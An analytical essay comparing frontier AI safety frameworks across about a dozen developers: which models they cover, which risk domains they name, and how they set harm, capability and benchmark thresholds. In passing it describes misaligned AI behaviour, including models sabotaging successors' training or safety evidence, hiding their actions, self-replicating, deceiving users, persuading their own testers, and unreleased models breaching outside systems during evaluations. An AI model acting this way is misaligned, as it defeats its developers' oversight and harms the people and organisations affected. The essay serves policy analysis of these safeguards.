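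"Tracked" has changed its meaning too. OpenAI introduced "Tracked Risk Categories" in 2023 for whole areas of risk, and a risk in one of them can be at the highest level on its scale. Microsoft uses "tracked" for the abilities it monitors. Google DeepMind adopted the word in April 2026 for its Tracked Capability Levels, which are by definition below critical.

### Structures that began with later adopters

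Meta worked in the opposite direction from most of the others, starting with catastrophic outcomes and then writing threat scenarios that could produce them. One outcome is the spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In one scenario for this outcome, small groups of such people consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. Meta set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario.

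The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief on thresholds explains this design by noting that many abilities have both good and bad uses, and that a scenario can remain a useful basis for testing while models change. The brief and Meta's framework came out at about the same time, and Meta is a member of the Forum, so it is hard to say which influenced the other.

Google DeepMind has moved somewhat in the same direction. Its 2024 biological level concerned helping a non-expert develop known threats. By version 3.0, in 2025, the level concerned whether a model's help to people "in reference scenarios" would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. The change may reflect Meta's influence, perhaps through the Forum, but Google DeepMind does not list Meta among its sources.

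Meta has since changed the test, and under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* a model meets the threshold if it would "substantially contribute" to a scenario. Under the older wording, Meta could have argued that a dangerous model fell below the threshold because an attacker had another way to achieve the same result. The new wording makes that argument harder. Meta also dropped the explicit promise to "stop development" from the sentence about the critical threshold, and that sentence now refers only to a table of measures.

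Nvidia departs further from the leading three by making a model's risk category depend on its capabilities, its intended use and its level of autonomy. The same model could therefore fall into different categories in a research tool and in a system that acts without supervision. In 2024 Naver had a similar matrix for misuse, which took account of a system's purpose and its need for safeguards. Either company could have developed this approach without the other, since product-safety engineers have long rated risk by use. The approach suits suppliers that know how their models will be used, but works less well for general-purpose models.

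## Which models each framework covers

A company's promises to test, protect or halt apply only to the models its framework covers. A dangerous ability in any other model may go unnoticed, because the company has not promised to test for it. Frameworks often define their coverage in a few words, such as Amazon's "an Amazon frontier model".

### How companies draw the line

A company can choose which models its framework covers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It knows this figure before it runs any tests, but two models with the same compute can differ a lot in ability. It can instead compare a model with the best existing ones, set a minimum benchmark score, or, more simply, name a class, such as every model it releases to the public. It can also decide case by case. Most companies mix these methods.

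| Developer | Wording that sets the scope | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "all publicly deployed models", plus some internal ones | Named class |
| OpenAI | Deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" | Company's judgment of ability |
| Google DeepMind | "a new frontier AI model" | Named class |
| Microsoft | Models "in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws" | Compute, then benchmarks |
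| Amazon | "an Amazon frontier model" | Named class |
| Meta (2025 text, since replaced) | "frontier AI" | Named class |
| xAI | "its AI models" | Named class |
| Nvidia | Risk category depends on capabilities, intended use and autonomy | Company's judgment |
| Cohere | "Frontier Model", in the title | Named class |
| Magic | "frontier coding models" | Benchmark score |

The wording for the last six companies comes from METR's December 2025 comparison.

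OpenAI's test is the only one in the table that starts with how dangerous a deployment could be. Because it applies to deployments rather than models, the same model can come back into scope when OpenAI offers it in a new way. A deployment is covered if it might reach a capability threshold and no Safeguards Report (OpenAI's written case that its protections are adequate) already addresses the risk. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, decides doubtful cases.

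xAI has the broadest class, since "its AI models" leaves nothing out. But xAI describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", so a covered model is not guaranteed any particular treatment.

"Frontier" is the hardest word to define. The Seoul commitments, which all ten companies signed, define it as general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. By that definition, a model can stop being a frontier model because another developer releases a better one. "An Amazon frontier model" could also mean Amazon's best model, however it compares with other companies' models. Amazon has evaluated one of its Nova models under the framework, so it counts at least some of its own models as frontier models, but it's unclear which definition it uses.

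### Microsoft's screening and Magic's trigger

A model enters the first stage of Microsoft's two-stage testing if it is subject to the frontier-model rules of an applicable law, such as the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. A model also enters if Microsoft fine-tunes it (trains it further) using more than one third of the compute that went into the original, whether the original is Microsoft's or another developer's. If Microsoft does not know how much compute another developer used, it sets the limit at one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

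This first stage, the leading indicator assessment, consists of benchmarks in six general skills:

- general reasoning;
- scientific and mathematical reasoning;
- reasoning over long texts;
- spatial understanding;
- autonomy, planning and tool use;
- advanced software engineering.

Microsoft runs the assessment during and at the end of pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), after the later training that shapes the model's behavior, and before deployment. It repeats the assessment at least every six months to catch capability gains from fine-tuning and new tools. A model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to the deeper assessment.

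Microsoft does not specify what benchmark score counts as showing frontier capabilities. One of its conditions for choosing a benchmark is that the best models typically score below 70%, so it has to switch to harder benchmarks as models improve. If Microsoft judges a model by its score on the current benchmarks, the level of capability that prompts a closer look will rise as the industry advances. A model that would have prompted one in 2025 could then fail to do so in 2027, even if it could help someone build a weapon.

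The screen could also miss a specialized model. A small model trained only on biological data might use too little compute to be screened, and even if it were screened, it would do badly at software engineering. Microsoft acknowledges part of the problem and intends to move toward screening directly for dangerous abilities as tests for them mature. G42 is more explicit about specialized models, and METR quotes it as saying that it must develop measures for biological design tools even though there is less research on evaluating them.

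The one-third rule exempts a lot of fine-tuning on large models. If a base model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, the rule would apply only once Microsoft had used more than 10^26 operations to fine-tune it. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of that. If a model has already been through the deeper assessment, Microsoft will assess it again after significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous ability, regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning used. That commitment doesn't cover another company's model that Microsoft has never assessed.

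Magic's trigger has fewer steps. A score above 50% on LiveCodeBench leads to tests for dangerous capabilities, which Magic intends to cover cyberattacks, automated AI research, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, and potentially biological weapons.

The trigger is clear, and outsiders can check it if Magic publishes the score. It is also fixed, so a competitor's progress cannot take a Magic model out of scope. Leading general-purpose models had passed 50% by 2025, so any coding model good enough to sell in 2026 would very likely meet it. Its weakness is that a model could become useful to someone making a biological weapon while still mediocre at programming, although this is less likely at a company that builds only coding models.

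### Five cases

The table applies each company's wording to five kinds of model. "Unsettled" means the wording could support either answer. The entries for Amazon, Meta, xAI and Magic are interpretations of short passages and are less certain than those in the first four rows.

| Developer | Used only inside the company | Fine-tuned version of a covered model | Own model with released weights | Another developer's model on its cloud | Dangerous but behind the frontier |
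|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Some | Yes, if public | Yes | No | Yes, if public |
| OpenAI | Some | If much more capable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Some | If materially more capable | Yes | No | Optional |
| Microsoft | Yes | After large or risky changes | Yes | Only if Microsoft fine-tunes it | First stage only, perhaps |
| Amazon | Unsettled | Before major updates | Yes, if "frontier" | No | Unsettled |
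| Meta (2025 text) | Yes, if "frontier" | Unsettled | Yes, if "frontier" | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| xAI | Unsettled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Magic | Yes, above 50% | Yes, above 50% | Yes, above 50% | Unsettled | Yes, above 50% |

Nvidia and Cohere are missing because METR found no capability threshold in either framework. Even if their wording made clear whether a model was covered in all five cases, a covered model would get only general precautions, such as Cohere's limits on staff access to weights. Nvidia's risk categories depend on intended use, which implies that a model fine-tuned for a riskier use should get a new rating.

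**Internal models.** Unreleased models have already caused harm outside the companies that built them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face in 2026, and that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models reached real organizations' systems during evaluations. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks each cover internal models only in part.

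Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if the model could pose risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research, and if those risks significantly exceed the ones it has already reported. This includes at least any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model goes well beyond what it has publicly analyzed. The test for internal models does not cover biological weapons, so an unreleased model with a new ability to design pathogens would not qualify on that ground alone, even though someone could steal it.

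OpenAI's framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. OpenAI can also select a version of a model for assessment during development if it forecasts a severe risk. It applied the framework to Astra before releasing the model, so it has used the clause at least once. The company's compliance framework is narrower on internal deployment, which OpenAI says it covers "in some cases", and only for risks from models that get around human oversight.

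Google DeepMind schedules its main assessment before a new model's first external deployment, so this schedule doesn't cover models used only internally. It partly fills this gap for automated AI research, where it may use evidence of how much its models are speeding up its own work. It also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use once a model crosses the research threshold. For misuse, it requires deployment safeguards only for external releases.

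Microsoft's framework has the broadest wording of the four because screening starts during pre-training, before anyone has decided on a release. Meta's 2025 promise to stop development also covered unreleased models. Amazon's firmest promise is about deployment, so it is unclear what the company would do with a dangerous model that only its own engineers use.

**Fine-tuned versions.** Companies release modified models constantly, and a full assessment of each would be expensive. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version only if it is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To check this, it looks at the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may run a lighter set of its danger tests. Similarly, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safeguards for models that it fine-tunes or distills (trains on a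 larger model's outputs) from one that did not reach its High threshold, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in ability.

Both rules cover gains in capability. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals without changing its knowledge, which makes the same ability easier to misuse. OpenAI's rule can cover this case because a version comes back into scope if the old Safeguards Report no longer fits it. Google DeepMind's two conditions would not require a new capability assessment for a version with weaker refusals but no new ability.

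**Released weights.** When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and retrain the model, and the company cannot take it back. OpenAI treats releasing weights as a change that can bring an existing model back into scope, and says its tests should then include fine-tuning, since an attacker could fine-tune the model too. Microsoft similarly counts "the ability to fine-tune the model" as a material change. Google DeepMind also covers open models, but it can accept a lower level of security for one that has crossed a threshold if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. Anthropic's phrase "all publicly deployed models" presumably includes open ones. None of these four companies promises to assess what others build from its weights.

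**Hosted models.** Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell access to other developers' models through their clouds. Google DeepMind's framework refers throughout to "our models", and Amazon's is limited to Amazon's own. Microsoft's is a little less clear, because Microsoft screens "any model" that falls under the relevant laws. But the framework describes the process as one for Microsoft's own most advanced models, and the process includes testing during pre-training, which Microsoft could hardly do for a model someone else trained. The framework almost certainly covers a hosted model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it heavily.

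This is reasonable when the original developer has a framework. Anthropic's policy, for example, covers Claude whether customers buy it from Anthropic or through Amazon. But it leaves a gap for developers such as Mistral AI, which had published no framework when METR last updated its index. Microsoft and Amazon have both offered Mistral's models, and neither company's frontier framework would require testing them for dangerous abilities, though Microsoft's ordinary AI governance rules may still apply.

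### A dangerous model behind the frontier

The fifth case matters most for later adopters, because several of them build models that trail the best. Suppose the leading models become able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and their developers add strong safeguards. A year later, a trailing company's model gains the same ability. It is now as dangerous as the leading models were when they needed safeguards, but those models have since advanced further. If the trailing company's framework covers only frontier models, meaning those that match the most advanced ones, the company has promised nothing about this model.

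A defender of the relative definition can reply that such a model adds little risk, because anyone who wants this kind of help could already get it from a better model. Testing and guarding the weaker one would therefore cost money without protecting anyone.

The reply works if attackers can actually use the better model. It is most convincing when an equally capable open-weight model is already in circulation, since no safeguard on a new model can undo that. It fails when the leaders have restricted the ability in their own models. An attacker blocked by OpenAI's filters would look for the most capable model without filters, which could easily be the trailing one, so the weaker model adds more risk as the leaders' safeguards become more effective.

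Timing is also a problem. The risk a model adds depends on what it can do and what else is available, so a company has to test the model before it can judge that risk. Microsoft does compare a model with existing tools, including open-weight models, but mostly in its deeper assessment, which a model reaches only if it shows frontier capabilities in the first stage. OpenAI also lets competitors' releases affect its safeguards, under conditions that apply after a model is already in scope.

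Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat models behind the frontier differently. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every public model, however far behind, although Anthropic will probably analyze similar models together. It also promises to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to what competitors' models already make possible. OpenAI covers a trailing model if the model could reach a threshold and no existing report addresses the risk. Google DeepMind says only that it "may" check models behind the frontier to see whether they need a full assessment.

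### The legal tests

California's SB 53 avoids the ambiguity of "frontier" by defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers of such models must publish a framework if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, such as publishing information about a new model when they release it.

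A fixed compute test also covers trailing developers if they train on a large scale. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations stays covered no matter how far competitors move ahead. But the test measures training compute, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below California's threshold but above the EU's, since the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Microsoft would screen the model because the EU's rules apply. OpenAI would have to consider it under the Preparedness Framework, which, as the company notes in its compliance document, does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

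Microsoft ties its framework's scope to the law, so outsiders can check the definition and the company cannot quietly narrow it. The drawback is that legislators now control part of a voluntary framework. If the EU raised its threshold, fewer Microsoft models would need screening, even if the company left its framework unchanged.

The revenue test makes no difference to Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta or Nvidia, which all earn far more than $500 million, but it could exempt a start-up. A company like Magic could train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and California would not require it to have a framework if it had too few customers to earn that much. Its voluntary policy would then be the main public statement of what it intended to do about a dangerous ability.

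How widely SB 53 should apply is still under discussion. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy, and notes that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If evidence is the aim, leaving out small developers not only leaves the risk from their own models uncovered but also means regulators learn less about how dangerous abilities spread after the leading developers reach them.

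Including small developers can also be difficult, since a start-up may not have the staff to run a large safety program. Under Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, third parties would decide which developers must produce a risk analysis, while trying to spare smaller ones unnecessary work. This could cover a small company with a dangerous model that a revenue test would miss. But someone would need to know what the model could do before deciding whether its developer had to analyze its risks.

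## Differences in the risks covered

Each company promises to test the models its framework covers, but only for certain kinds of harm. The table shows which risk domains each company names in its voluntary framework. It is based on METR's December 2025 list, with updated rows for companies that have since changed their frameworks. "No" means that the framework does not name the domain, though the company may deal with it elsewhere.

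| Developer (date of text) | Chemical, biological | Radiological, nuclear | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control, misalignment | Manipulation | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Automated research in other fields |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Yes | Research only | Yes | Yes | Research only | No | – |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
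| Microsoft (February 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Meta (April 2026) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | – |
| Amazon (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
| xAI (August 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | – |
| Magic (2025 list) | Biological, "potentially" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| G42 (2025 list) | Biological | No | Yes | No | No | No | – |
| Naver (2025 list) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Other misuse |
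| Nvidia (2025 list) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Unlawful discrimination at scale |
| Cohere (2025 list) | No | No | Malware | No | No | No | Child sexual exploitation, discrimination, insecure code |

The rows for Microsoft and Meta combine METR's entries with the domains those companies added in 2026. Microsoft added loss of control and manipulation, and Meta added loss of control. Naver has revised its framework since METR's list, so its row may be out of date.

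The companies most often name biological weapons and cyberattack as risks. Every company except Cohere names biological weapons, and nine explicitly name cyberattack. Seven name loss of control, six name automated AI research, five name radiological and nuclear weapons, and three name manipulation. Google DeepMind and Microsoft name all six domains while Anthropic names three, so the leading three companies do not differ as a group from the rest.

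The biggest correction to METR's list is the "No" for Anthropic under cyberattack. Anthropic's current policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattack, even though its models are capable of hacking. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the non-profit Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade AI companies, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser.

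Anthropic does cover cyberattack in its compliance framework, along with all four kinds of weapon, sabotage by AI and loss of control. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) also asked for a law requiring developers to test for it. The voluntary policy doesn't explain why it leaves cyberattack out. Anthropic reserves that policy for the gravest risks, and may think most cyberattacks aren't that serious. OpenAI evidently judges the risk differently, since it paused training jobs over it in August.

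### What companies mean by loss of control

The loss-of-control column covers several concerns that need different tests. Magic considers a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. xAI looks at tendencies, such as deceiving the user, as the Future of Life Institute notes in a comparison of the 2025 texts.

Anthropic also considers how a model is used. Its threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects systems to meet these conditions first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A model could do well on xAI's honesty benchmark and still meet Anthropic's threshold, which depends on what the model could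 do if it tried.

OpenAI's voluntary framework has no domain for misalignment. It treats long-range autonomy as a research category and handles misalignment mostly through safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, points out that cyberattack is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. The link makes some sense, because a model that escapes its developer's control can do more damage if it can also hack. But a model that was very good at AI research and mediocre at hacking would not trigger those safeguards at OpenAI's High level, and it could be more worrying than a model that was good at hacking.

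Unlike the other domains, automated AI research does no direct harm. Google DeepMind calls it a "cross-cutting risk factor" that could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general, and now groups it with misalignment. Anthropic argues that it could make every other threat develop very quickly. Meta's 2025 framework may have left it out because Meta started from a set of catastrophic outcomes, and faster research is not itself one of them.

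### Reasons for leaving a risk out

Cohere leaves out autonomous AI and some weapons risks because it considers the evidence for them immature. It focuses on everyday harms to its business customers. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, because a company with a limited safety budget can measure how often its model writes insecure code but may learn very little from testing for a danger that nobody has observed.

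Frontier safety frameworks are meant to address dangers for which the evidence is still incomplete. Stelling and colleagues note that some of the possible harms are irreversible or global, so developers can't count on learning from accidents as other industries did. A company that waits for mature evidence of a biological attack will act too late. Evidence on weapons had also begun to appear by early 2025. METR cites OpenAI's finding that versions of its deep research tool without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

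Cohere could fairly argue that its models are less capable than OpenAI's, but it would need tests to support that claim. A smaller company can address a risk even when it is uncertain about it. Magic, for example, lists biological weapons as only "potentially" a concern but still commits to developing tests for them.

In 2025 Anthropic also left out highly persuasive AI because, after consulting experts, it considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood". Google DeepMind, by contrast, included misalignment that year as an exploratory domain. It now has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which are a model's abilities to hide what it is doing and to recognize its circumstances.

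OpenAI is more specific about why it gives nuclear weapons less attention. In its compliance framework, it argues that the necessary expertise is considerable and classified, that fissile material and specialized equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. The physical barriers are a good reason to put biology first, but the secrecy is a weaker one because it makes the risk hard for OpenAI to assess without reducing it. OpenAI says it will work with national security bodies on how to assess the risk.

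### OpenAI and persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI tracked persuasion as a separate risk category. A model would reach the critical level if it could create content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 rather than moving it to the research categories, as it did with autonomy.

OpenAI gave three reasons for excluding persuasion from its framework. First, its rules already prohibit using its products to manipulate political views, and it monitors for influence operations. Second, many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content, which it supports. Third, persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm.

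In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running commentary on AI, finds this unconvincing. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with the milder forms of the problem, but doubts that laws or labels could contain a model able to convince almost anyone of almost anything. The only technical ground Mowshowitz could find for the exclusion was the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion is slow, and people can in principle change their minds again. But they may not want to once the model has persuaded them, and a sufficiently persuasive model might even convince its testers that it is not persuasive.

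I think the objection is convincing against dropping the category altogether, but less clearly so against the decision not to restrict models for persuasion in 2025. OpenAI may have been right that existing models posed only ordinary, reversible risks. However, a framework is supposed to prepare for later models, and making persuasion a research category would have taken OpenAI little effort.

Thirteen months later, OpenAI listed harmful manipulation in its compliance framework, almost certainly for legal reasons. The EU's code of practice lets companies identify some risks for themselves, but its signatories must always include four: cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's compliance framework covers exactly these four. Anthropic wrote its own compliance framework for California's law, and its announcement of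 that framework does not list manipulation.

OpenAI still prefers monitoring for manipulation after release to testing a model beforehand, and calls its approach "exploratory". Its compliance framework sets three tiers of capability for each of the other three domains but none for manipulation. The EU code asks for measurable tiers for every risk a signatory identifies, so this looks like a gap. But the published text is only a summary of the document OpenAI keeps for the EU, and the full version may go further.

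### Naming a risk and modelling it

Companies commonly name a domain without working out how a model would cause harm in it, and OpenAI's entry for manipulation is an extreme case. A *threat model* describes who might cause the harm, what they would need, and which step the AI model would make easier. Without one, a company has little basis for deciding what to test. OpenAI's tiers for weapons have a milder version of the same weakness. The heading covers nuclear and radiological weapons, but the descriptions of the two higher tiers mention only biological and chemical ones.

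Among the 2025 frameworks, Meta's had the most developed threat models. Meta began with three catastrophic outcomes involving chemical and biological weapons and wrote one or two scenarios for each. The scenarios differ in the attackers' skill and resources and in whether the weapon is already known or new. For a scenario involving a small group with little training, the company should test how much the model helps novices, but such a test would show very little about the risk from a well-funded team of experts.

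xAI took a narrower approach. It identified five critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, with advice from outside experts, and restricts its models from giving detailed help with any of them. A list like this is practical, because engineers can build a filter around each step, and blocking a single step may be enough if the attacker has no other way to complete it. But the Future of Life Institute notes that xAI did not combine the steps into scenarios. The list therefore doesn't show which attackers would be stuck without the model, or how much a leak at one step would matter. xAI also did this only for biological and chemical weapons.

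Most of the other later frameworks give less detail. G42 defines its two domains in a few sentences each. METR's list gives only one example of the misuse Naver covers, biochemical weapons. The 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were not much more detailed. All three described threat modelling as part of their process, and OpenAI requires an internal group to approve its threat models, but the Future of Life Institute found no list of scenarios or complete risk model in any of them.

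Anthropic and Google DeepMind now publish more of their threat modelling outside their frameworks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out a threat model for misalignment, assesses pathways to harm separately, and argues that the threat modelling is sufficient. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on threat modelling for weapons. Comparing only the frameworks therefore makes both companies look less thorough than they are. However, a report on one model does not commit the company to doing the same for the next. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring every Risk Report to specify its threat models, including at least those in the policy's table.

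According to the *AI Safety Index*, Meta's current framework explains in more detail than its 2025 one how the company identifies risks and models threats. The index also counts Meta's provisions on loss of control among the industry's constructive attempts at existential safety. However, its reviewers judged those attempts, including the ones by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, "entirely inadequate".

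### Risks that nobody has listed

Even a good threat model only helps with dangers someone has already thought of. Stelling and colleagues, who scored the 2025 frameworks for SaferAI, gave most companies scores close to zero for their commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The frameworks mostly start from fixed categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and don't explain how the company would notice a threat outside them.

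Many companies pay people to attack their models, through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and rewards for reporting flaws. The Future of Life Institute mentions such programs at Anthropic and OpenAI as possible sources of information about unknown threats. But these programs tend to find new ways to cause known harms. Someone hired to get weapons advice past a filter has little reason to look for kinds of harm the company hasn't listed. The EU code calls for broader, open-ended testing meant to reveal unexpected behavior and the limits of what a model can do.

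The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies, five of which had published a framework. Among those five, Meta had the most definite process for identifying new risks in 2025. It held workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes or scenarios, and planned to design tests for whatever they found. A workshop depends on what the experts can imagine, whereas open-ended testing can turn up something nobody expected. Google DeepMind promises to keep assessing whether other domains could produce severe risks, drawing on its own experts and outside research, but sets no schedule. xAI had no explicit process, though it emphasized realistic test environments, which might expose unexpected risks.

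OpenAI took a step backwards when its 2025 framework dropped "unknown unknowns", a risk category in the 2023 version. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI now has to revise the framework after a new risk becomes known, when the point of the category was to prepare before then. The category alone would not have detected new risks, however. The larger obstacle is the test that OpenAI adopted at the same time for deciding which capabilities to track, which requires a specific, plausible account of how a capability leads to severe harm. If testers found a strange new ability but could not yet say what harm it might do, it would not qualify for tracking.

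## Benchmark scores and qualitative descriptions as thresholds

Companies use "threshold" to mean an amount of harm, such as a number of deaths, or an ability that might lead to that harm, such as guiding a novice through making a known biological weapon. They also use it to mean a test score that they take as evidence about the ability. Ideally, a company would choose the harm it wants to prevent, work out which abilities could cause it, and then find a test that shows when a model has them. Most companies describe the abilities at some length but say much less about the harm or the test.

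### How much harm counts

OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), in the August version that METR compared, sets the threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses the same $1 billion figure but a lower casualty threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident.

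These gaps are large enough to change whether a realistic event counts as a catastrophe. Suppose a model gives expert-level help with a chemical attack that kills 60 people. This is a catastrophe under SB 53, but it falls below xAI's figure and far below OpenAI's. An attack on a power grid that causes $5 billion in damage is above xAI's figure but far below OpenAI's. SB 53 might not cover the grid attack if a human hacker directed it closely, whatever the damage, because the law's clause on cyberattacks applies to a model acting with no meaningful human oversight.

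The figures are used for different purposes, so a lower figure doesn't make a framework stricter. OpenAI uses its definition to choose which risks to track, and notes that its ordinary safeguards also deal with many smaller harms. xAI used its figure to pick out the user requests that most needed heightened safeguards. In SB 53, the figure defines the risks that a company's framework must address.

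None of the three includes a numerical probability. xAI referred to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of passing its figure, and SB 53 to a "foreseeable and material" one. Two companies could publish the same definition even if one would accept a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths and the other a one-in-a-hundred chance.

### Abilities, in the case of biological and chemical weapons

Biological and chemical weapons are the best domain for comparing descriptions of ability, because nearly every company has one for that domain. The table paraphrases the published thresholds. All but Google DeepMind's come from the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced their frameworks.

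| Developer | Help with known weapons | Help with new or more advanced weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | Significant help to people with a basic technical background in making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Substantial help to a moderately resourced state program |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the laboratory work without a person |
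| Google DeepMind (2026) | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | No separate threshold |
| Microsoft | High: meaningful help to someone with a science education. Critical: much lower barriers for a low-skilled person | High: meaningful help to an expert. Critical: the same, for a highly dangerous threat |
| Amazon | Enabling a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon | No separate threshold |
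| Meta (2025) | Small groups with low or moderate skill succeed at complex laboratory work | A group with extensive resources develops a new agent meaningfully faster |
| Magic | A non-expert can make a viable pandemic agent | An expert can make a new biological threat |
| G42 | Enabling someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon | Easier design of new weapons with much greater potential for damage |
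| xAI | No description of ability, only a score | No description of ability, only a score |

METR found no capability threshold for Naver, Nvidia or Cohere.

The thresholds for known weapons are similar but cover different steps. Anthropic's 2025 text and Amazon's cover both making and deploying a weapon, while OpenAI's High level refers only to creating the threat. A model that could help a student make a chemical or biological agent, but not spread it, would therefore reach OpenAI's High level and might not reach Anthropic's or Amazon's threshold.

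Thresholds that depend on adjectives such as "meaningful" or "significant" are a harder problem. Suppose a company runs an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Novices complete 20 percent of the steps in a harmless stand-in for weapons work on their own, and 30 percent with the model. Whether that help is "meaningful" or "significant" is a matter of opinion, and none of the thresholds in the table includes a figure that would settle it. Two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions from the same trial, and the company's own team could be influenced by its release deadline.

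Microsoft defends this looseness in a passage that METR quotes, saying that qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while the understanding of frontier risk is still developing. That was a fair point in 2025, when nobody knew which tests predicted real danger, but a company that wanted to keep its discretion would also make it.

A description doesn't guarantee that testers measure the ability it describes. OpenAI covers biological and chemical weapons in one category, but prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. A model that was unusually good at chemistry and average at biology could therefore be more dangerous than its results suggested. Microsoft's lowest level for weapons includes a model that "does not respond to queries" about them, so a model that knows a great deal but refuses to answer could get the same rating as one that knows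 nothing.

### xAI's benchmark limits

xAI has relied on scores more than any other company, apart from Magic with its coding-benchmark trigger. Its limits have changed with nearly every version of its framework.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February 2025, has a table of benchmarks with a limit for each. The limits were placeholders, written as "X%" with an example in brackets, and xAI intended them for future models only. It gave most of them a reference score for comparison.

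| Benchmark | Task | Example limit | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Questions on practical virology | 15% | Expert virologists 22.1%, best models 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 65% | GPT-4, 82.2% |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing altered laboratory protocols | 50% | Human experts, 79% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a protocol | 20% | Average expert, 38.4% |
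| Cybench | Professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | Best model of 2024, 35% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Multiple-choice questions on hacking | 50% | GPT-4, 55.3% |
| MASK | Staying honest under pressure to lie | Lies in under 50% of cases | None |

Existing models had exceeded the example limits on four of the six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill: the virology test, both WMDP tests and Cybench. GPT-4, then nearly two years old, had exceeded two of these limits.

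That seems absurd if the limits were meant to mark a new and dangerous level of ability. It makes more sense if xAI meant to test its models with the safeguards on, because a knowledgeable model could then score low by refusing to answer. xAI wrote that the benchmarks could measure both a model's ability and its "resistance" to helping with violence, so either reading is possible.

In its draft, xAI considered safeguards adequate "only if" the model's scores stayed within the limits. But it said it might still release a model that exceeded a limit if the expected benefits outweighed the risk, for instance because a model good at hacking would help defenders more than attackers.

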